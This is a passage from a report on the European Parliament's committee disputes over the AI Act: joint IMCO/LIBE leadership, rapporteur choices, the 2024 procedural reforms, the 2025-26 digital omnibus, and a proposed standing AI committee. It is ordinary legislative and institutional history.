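| ITRE | Eva Maydell (EPP) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | 15 |
| | | Measures for small companies and start-ups | 55 | 62 |
| CULT | Marcel Kolaja (Greens/EFA) | Classification of systems as high-risk | 6 | 6 |

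ITRE had exclusive competence over its two articles. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) confirms that JURI had exclusive competence in areas including transparency and human oversight. CULT only shared Article 6 with the lead committees. JURI and ITRE also had shared competence over other provisions, but neither the minutes nor Taylor Wessing's list names them.

eco's newsletter described JURI as "left with only individual articles", which undersells them. The proposal set seven substantive requirements for high-risk systems, in Articles 9 to 15, and three of the seven went to JURI or ITRE. IMCO and LIBE kept risk management, data quality, technical documentation and record-keeping. They also kept the banned practices in Article 5, including the limits on police biometrics, and most of the rules on supervision and enforcement. So the joint leads controlled the most contested political questions,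 while two other committees had firm rights over a good part of the technical core.

Two more committees gave ordinary opinions. Susana Solís Pérez (Renew Europe, Spain) wrote the one for Environment and Josianne Cutajar (S&D, Malta) the one for Transport, according to the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 21 mars 2022* (2022), the Swedish edition of the minutes of a later joint meeting. By that meeting, Environment had a draft opinion and amendments, while the agenda listed no draft from JURI or ITRE. Environment had not waited for the dispute over who would lead to be settled. JURI's opinion, which the European Parliament published in September 2022, is addressed to IMCO and LIBE together.

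### Did AIDA produce the rapporteurs?

At least five of these seven members sat on AIDA: Tudorache as chair, Voss as rapporteur, Maydell as the EPP's coordinator, and Benifei and Solís Pérez as members. AIDA had 33 seats in a Parliament of 705, so seven rapporteurs picked at random would have included, on average, fewer than one AIDA member.

In each committee, the coordinators decide which political group gets a report, and the group then chooses the rapporteur. IMCO's coordinators used a points system. The European Parliament recorded that at their October meeting S&D took a report on radio equipment, the future common charger law, for two points, and Renew Europe took an opinion for half a point. AIDA had no part in this bidding. When the ITRE opinion went to the EPP in December, Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported that this was "as expected". Maydell's name came later.

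The political groups had also chosen AIDA's members, and they picked people who were already working on digital policy. Voss's liability report would have made him a plausible rapporteur for JURI even if he had never attended an AIDA meeting. Much of the overlap probably exists because the same groups chose the same specialists twice.

AIDA's influence cannot explain the choice of lead committees either. Its rapporteur belonged to the committee that lost the joint lead on 1 December, and its chair worked in the committee that gained it. To steer the outcome, AIDA would have had to work against one of its two leading figures.

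Tudorache's appointment is the best evidence that AIDA had some influence. The attendance lists for the joint meetings of January and March 2022 list him as a substitute, so LIBE seems to have given the largest technology file of the term to someone who was not one of its full members. Renew Europe had probably settled on him before the decision to share the file, because eco's newsletter already names him for LIBE while reproducing a draft IMCO agenda for 9 December that still showed IMCO as the only responsible committee and Benifei as the only rapporteur. He had chaired AIDA for over a year and was the group's most visible member on the subject, which seems the best explanation for choosing him over a full member of LIBE. However, Renew Europe had obtained that chair in the political groups' bargain of 2020, so even here AIDA's influence depended on how the groups had divided posts among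 themselves.

Bargaining between the political groups explains which committees led and which parties held the reports. AIDA may have influenced which member a party put forward. This influence is fairly clear in Tudorache's case and much less clear in the others.

### The first joint meeting, 25 January 2022

IMCO and LIBE first met jointly on 25 January 2022, nine months after the Commission proposed the Act. In statements issued beforehand in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), both co-rapporteurs went beyond their own committees' fields. Benifei, for the internal market committee, wanted AI systems to "respect our fundamental rights and freedoms", while Tudorache, for the civil liberties committee, wanted a balance between fundamental rights and "boosting Europe's competitiveness and capacity to innovate".

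Cavazzini and López Aguilar chaired the meeting together. The European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 januari 2022* (2022) records that Roberto Viola, who headed the Commission department for digital policy, presented the proposal and that fifteen members then spoke. Benifei and Tudorache spoke first, and Voss spoke fourth. Members questioned Viola and raised concerns about the draft for two and a half hours, according to Table.Media's *European Parliament starts negotiations on AI regulation* (2022). Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, surveillance issue debated in European Parliament committee* reports that the Commission presented the text as a possible "international model" and that most members welcomed it. The article's title indicates that members also raised surveillance.

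The meeting closed at 16.15, and IMCO's coordinators began their own half an hour later. The European Parliament's minutes show the AI Act first on their list of conflicts, now with a final decision beside it. Next was the law on political advertising, which the Parliament had referred to IMCO in December. CULT was already requesting the joint committee procedure for that law.

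## How the shared lead worked and why the dispute returned, 2022 to 2026

Benifei and Tudorache presented a single draft report to IMCO and LIBE on 11 May 2022, three and a half months after the committees first met jointly. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'* reports that the co-rapporteurs chose the broadest possible definition of AI, because Tudorache thought a narrow one would leave gaps. They also added systems to the high-risk list, including those that parties use to influence voters and those intended for children. Most members welcomed the draft. Voss worried that it might hinder the development of AI, and Deirdre Clune, an Irish EPP member of IMCO, said that industry and academics found some definitions complicated.

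Members then tabled some 3,000 amendments. The two committees debated them on 30 June and met again on 26 October to consider compromise texts. The European Parliament's *Minutes Meeting of Wednesday 26 October 2022* (2022) show that Cavazzini and López Aguilar jointly chaired a 46-minute meeting with nine volumes of amendments on the agenda, so the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs must have done most of the bargaining elsewhere. The EPP, Renew Europe and the Greens each had one speaker from IMCO and one from LIBE, which suggests that the bargaining was slow because each group had to agree a line among its own members in two committees before it could negotiate with the others.

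The joint committee adopted its report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, and the plenary approved the negotiating position on 14 June by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December, after a final round of more than 37 hours. Agence Europe reported that IMCO and LIBE approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. The plenary approved it on 13 March.

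### How they settled remote biometric identification

LIBE's strongest claim was to the rules on remote biometric identification. The Commission had proposed to restrict only live use by the police, with exceptions.

The draft of May 2022 evidently contained no full ban, because several members of Benifei's own group, the S&D, announced when he presented it that they would table one. The co-rapporteurs had most likely included only what both of them accepted and left the rest to amendments. Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act* describes their successors' 2026 draft revising the Act as limited to the points on which the two rapporteurs could agree.

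Support for a ban grew quickly. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* found a "broad consensus" in favour by the debate of 30 June. According to the European Parliament's summary, the joint report banned live identification in publicly accessible spaces altogether. It also banned identification from recorded footage, except when the police were prosecuting serious crimes and had a judge's authorisation. That exception was probably a concession made to secure the complete ban on live use, since it let investigators keep using identification in the cases where it is hardest to oppose.

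The disagreement was between political groups more than between committees. When the text reached the plenary in June 2023, the EPP tried and failed to restore exceptions for live identification, such as searches for missing children. The member governments then won back most of those exceptions in negotiations, in which both co-rapporteurs gave up much of the stricter rule they had defended. Under the final Act, the police may use live identification to search for certain victims, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes, subject to authorisation by a judge or an independent authority.

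### What sharing cost, and what it changed

The argument over who would lead probably caused more delay than the shared lead itself. The Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six months before the Parliament. If the Parliament had started work in April 2021 and kept the same pace, it would have finished in about November 2022, slightly before the Council.

The delay was useful in one respect, because the joint committee was still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and could respond in its own report. The committee proposed a European AI Office that would, among other things, monitor "foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind such chatbots. If Parliament had finished in November, it would have had to improvise its position during the trilogues.

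It is harder to say how sharing the lead changed the text. Benifei, the co-rapporteur for IMCO, pressed for an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights before anyone could use a high-risk system. Tudorache, the co-rapporteur for LIBE, reassured makers of general-purpose systems that they would not have to bear a "regulatory burden". The two did not divide the work so that LIBE added the rights and IMCO protected the single market, and their parties and personal views seem to have mattered at least as much as their committees.

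LIBE's place may have mattered more because it kept JURI out. If the group leaders had followed the recommendation of October 2021, JURI would have shared the lead, probably with Voss as its rapporteur. Voss had wanted live facial recognition "in select locations", so the joint draft would have started from a different position. But the plenary rejected the EPP's exceptions in 2023 and could have removed Voss's as well, so the final difference might have been small.

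The AI Office also settled a question from AIDA, which was whether to prefer a board of national authorities or an EU agency. Benifei and Tudorache had each tried to stop AIDA from preferring the board. Their report on the Act proposed an independent AI Office in Brussels, accountable to the Parliament and the Council. The final Act kept the name but made the office part of the Commission, working beside a board of member states.

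### The new rules on committee disputes

Table.Media was already reporting on plans to prevent such disputes in October 2022, while the joint committee was working on its compromises. In January 2023 the Conference of Presidents set up a working group on parliamentary reform, at the proposal of Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's President. The plenary adopted the resulting rules on 10 April 2024, four weeks after its final vote on the AI Act. Mańko (2024), in *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure*, explains the new procedure for draft laws:

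1. The President refers the proposal to one committee, or to two or three acting jointly. In cases of doubt, the President can first ask the committee chairs for a recommendation.
2. A committee or a political group has two weeks to challenge the referral. It must give a detailed written justification and a worked-out alternative based on Annex VI.
3. The Conference of Presidents can ask the committee chairs for a recommendation, which they must adopt at their next meeting.
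4. The Conference of Presidents decides at its own next meeting, provided the recommendation has arrived at least a week before.

If no one challenges the referral, it becomes final after two weeks. When the President has consulted the chairs beforehand, only political groups can challenge it.

The groups had disagreed about several of these points. In the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure* (2024), the EPP asked for a one-week deadline, while two S&D members warned that this could lead committee secretariats to lodge challenges as a precaution. Those S&D members and the Greens wanted only committees to be able to lodge ordinary challenges, and the Greens also wanted no more than two lead committees. The plenary kept the two-week deadline, allowed three lead committees and gave political groups the right to challenge. That right formalised the role the groups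 had already played in 2021, when their leaders decided the outcome.

The joint procedure became easier to justify because the "indissociably" test was dropped. It now requires only that two or three committees are competent and that none has the stronger claim. Their chairs take turns presiding unless they agree otherwise, and all their members count as a single committee for quorums and majorities.

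Associated committees disappeared. Some of their rights passed to every committee that gives an opinion. Its rapporteur can attend the shadow rapporteurs' meetings during the first reading, and the committee can table rejected amendments directly in plenary. But no committee now has "exclusive competence" over part of another committee's file. Under these rules, JURI could not have had exclusive competence over human oversight in the AI Act, nor ITRE over cybersecurity. A committee can now gain less without leading a file, which may give it more reason to fight for a share of the lead.

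The reform also created the temporary legislative committee, which the Conference of Presidents can propose for a single draft law as a last resort, if more than three committees are competent and none prevails. The political groups appoint its members, in principle from the committees involved, and no other committee may give an opinion. This is close to what Voss had wanted in 2021, except that the committee dissolves once the law is adopted and the Parliament no longer needs to scrutinise it. The AI Act might have qualified, since four committees sought all or part of the lead.

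For own-initiative reports, the committee chairs' recommendation takes effect if the Conference of Presidents fails to decide within six weeks. Mańko describes no such fallback for draft laws, which is a remaining weakness because delay does the most harm there. The chairs recommended IMCO and JURI on 8 October 2021, so under a six-week limit JURI would have become joint lead around 19 November instead of LIBE.

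### The dispute over the digital omnibus

The Parliament had to apply the new rules after 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed the digital omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that would postpone some of its obligations. The Parliament allocates each proposal separately, so IMCO and LIBE had no automatic right to revise the law they had written. According to MLex's *EU Parliament plans to use same committees on digital changes*, the Parliament planned to use the committees that had worked on the original laws. Committees still disputed the allocation, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, reported on 17 December that the Parliament had settled the dispute by confirming IMCO and LIBE.

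The European Parliament's (2026) joint report on the omnibus lists every committee involved but does not record who had challenged the lead. ITRE is the most likely challenger. Agence Europe's *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification 'omnibus'* reported that ITRE discussed the package with Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, on 3 December, while IMCO held its own discussion with a senior official. JURI appointed a rapporteur for an opinion the same day, so it seems to have accepted a secondary role two weeks before the settlement. ITRE received the lead on the separate data proposal, together with LIBE, and on 28 January it gave up its opinion on the AI proposal. It may have done so because it had lost a bid for the lead, or simply because it cared more about data.

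LIBE's political case had become stronger than its legal one. In 2021 it could point to Article 16, on data protection, but the omnibus report cites only Article 114, on the single market. The proposal still affected LIBE's field, since it let more companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias, but the 2021 precedent was probably the better argument. IMCO and LIBE were also sharing other work on AI by then. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026) shows that they jointly led on the Council of Europe's AI convention. The Parliament also had a joint working group on the AI Act's implementation, and the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2026) mentions its co-chairs in an account of a meeting with national parliaments that April.

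The new rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari (EPP, Sweden) for IMCO and Michael McNamara (Renew Europe, Ireland) for LIBE. McNamara was already co-chair of the working group, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). Benifei returned as shadow rapporteur in IMCO and Voss in LIBE, as Stieffatre reported in *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament*. In 2021 the EPP had held none of the four leading posts (the two rapporteurs and the two committee chairs), and S&D had held two. Now the EPP held two, with Kokalari and LIBE's chair, Javier Zarzalejos, and S&D held none.

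| Step | AI Act | Digital omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
| Lead committees settled | 1 December 2021 | by 17 December 2025 |
| Joint committee adopts its report | 11 May 2023 | 18 March 2026 |
| Plenary approves negotiating position | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Deal with the Council | 8 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Joint committee approves the deal | 13 February 2024 | 2 June 2026 |
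| Final plenary vote | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |

The 2025 dispute lasted at most four weeks, compared with more than seven months in 2021. The omnibus took 209 days from proposal to final vote, 15 fewer than the Parliament had needed to choose lead committees for the AI Act.

The new deadlines helped, but it is hard to say how much. The Parliament already had an arrangement it could reuse, whereas in 2021 it had to invent one. The omnibus was also a far smaller text, and everyone was in a hurry because the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. A new subject with no earlier law would be a harder test of the deadlines. Kokalari and McNamara took only eight weeks from their appointment to the committee vote, however, which shows that a shared lead need not be slow.

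Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Act Omnibus* on 5 March that the groups were considering splitting the vote because they could not agree on the most controversial measures, notably the powers of the AI Office. They reached a compromise within two weeks, and the joint committee adopted it by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The text included a ban on apps that generate fake nude images of real people. McNamara, quoted in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, was glad that it was acceptable to "at least the centrist parties". The plenary backed the position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

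The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) dates the Council's mandate to 13 March, so this time the Parliament was less than two weeks behind the governments. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) reported that the joint committee approved the final deal by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. Support was weaker in the plenary, where the European Parliament recorded 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

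The other committees had unequal chances to influence the text. JURI finished its opinion on 24 February and asked, among other things, for an end to the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules. The final law ended that overlap, though not necessarily because of the opinion. The Transport committee adopted its opinion, as a letter, on the same day that IMCO and LIBE voted.

### The request for a standing committee on AI

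In the first half of 2026, 45 members wrote to Metsola and the group chairs to ask for a permanent committee on AI and robotics. *Request for the Establishment of a Standing Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Guzenina, Picierno, Negrescu and colleagues, 2026) presents AI as a question of economic and military power, on which Europe is falling behind the United States and China. The proposed committee would monitor the technology, strengthen parliamentary oversight, develop a European strategy and see to "the timely adaptation of the regulatory framework".

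The signatories anticipated the objection that a new committee would take work from existing ones. They wrote that it "would not displace sector-specific work" elsewhere in the Parliament but would make that work easier and better coordinated. Their argument depends on whether the committee would handle draft laws, which they did not say. If Annex VI gave it AI legislation, IMCO and LIBE would lose their best-known file, despite the signatories' assurance. If not, it would be much like a permanent AIDA, and AIDA, which the letter does not mention, had found that other committees could ignore a coordinator without legislative power.

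Its foreign examples are also weak, because none is a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The signatories cite two bodies that are not parliamentary committees, a Council of Europe steering committee and a national AI council in Singapore. They also cite a Canadian parliamentary committee that covers science and research in general, and an Australian Senate committee on adopting AI, which was a select committee set up for a particular inquiry, as AIDA had been.

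The support was broad but had gaps among the members working on AI legislation. To Manifesto's *Joint letter Dimitris Tsiodras and 44 other MEPs to Roberta Metsola* lists members from 17 countries and four political groups. Sixteen came from the EPP, fifteen from S&D, nine from Renew Europe and four from The Left, and one was non-attached. Five were vice-presidents of the Parliament. S&D and The Left had opposed Voss's digital committee in 2021, so some opinions had changed. But no Green signed, and neither did any of the rapporteurs or shadow rapporteurs whom Stieffatre had named for the AI omnibus. Even Svenja Hahn, who had asked for a full digital committee in 2021, did not sign; she was now a shadow rapporteur in IMCO, and members who already work on AI legislation have little reason to want a new committee for it.

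Neither Metsola nor the group chairs are known to have answered by early December 2026. On 12 November, the plenary supported a more modest idea in a resolution on the institutional aspects of AI, which passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) describes the resolution's proposed "European Parliament AI observatory", an administrative unit that would support the committees and study how AI laws work in practice, at no extra cost to the budget.

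Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, the Greek member who drafted the resolution, had proposed the observatory in March, before the letter took its final form, so it was not a reply to the letter. The Greek text, the European Parliament's *Σχέδιο έκθεσης σχετικά με τις θεσμικές πτυχές της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), describes a permanent service for all committees, with no power to regulate or enforce. It would look for gaps and overlaps between the EU's AI laws, which is much of the coordination that the 45 members wanted, but officials would do the work and no committee would have to give up a file. Kefalogiannis added that the observatory's functions might grow as AI legislation cut across more fields.
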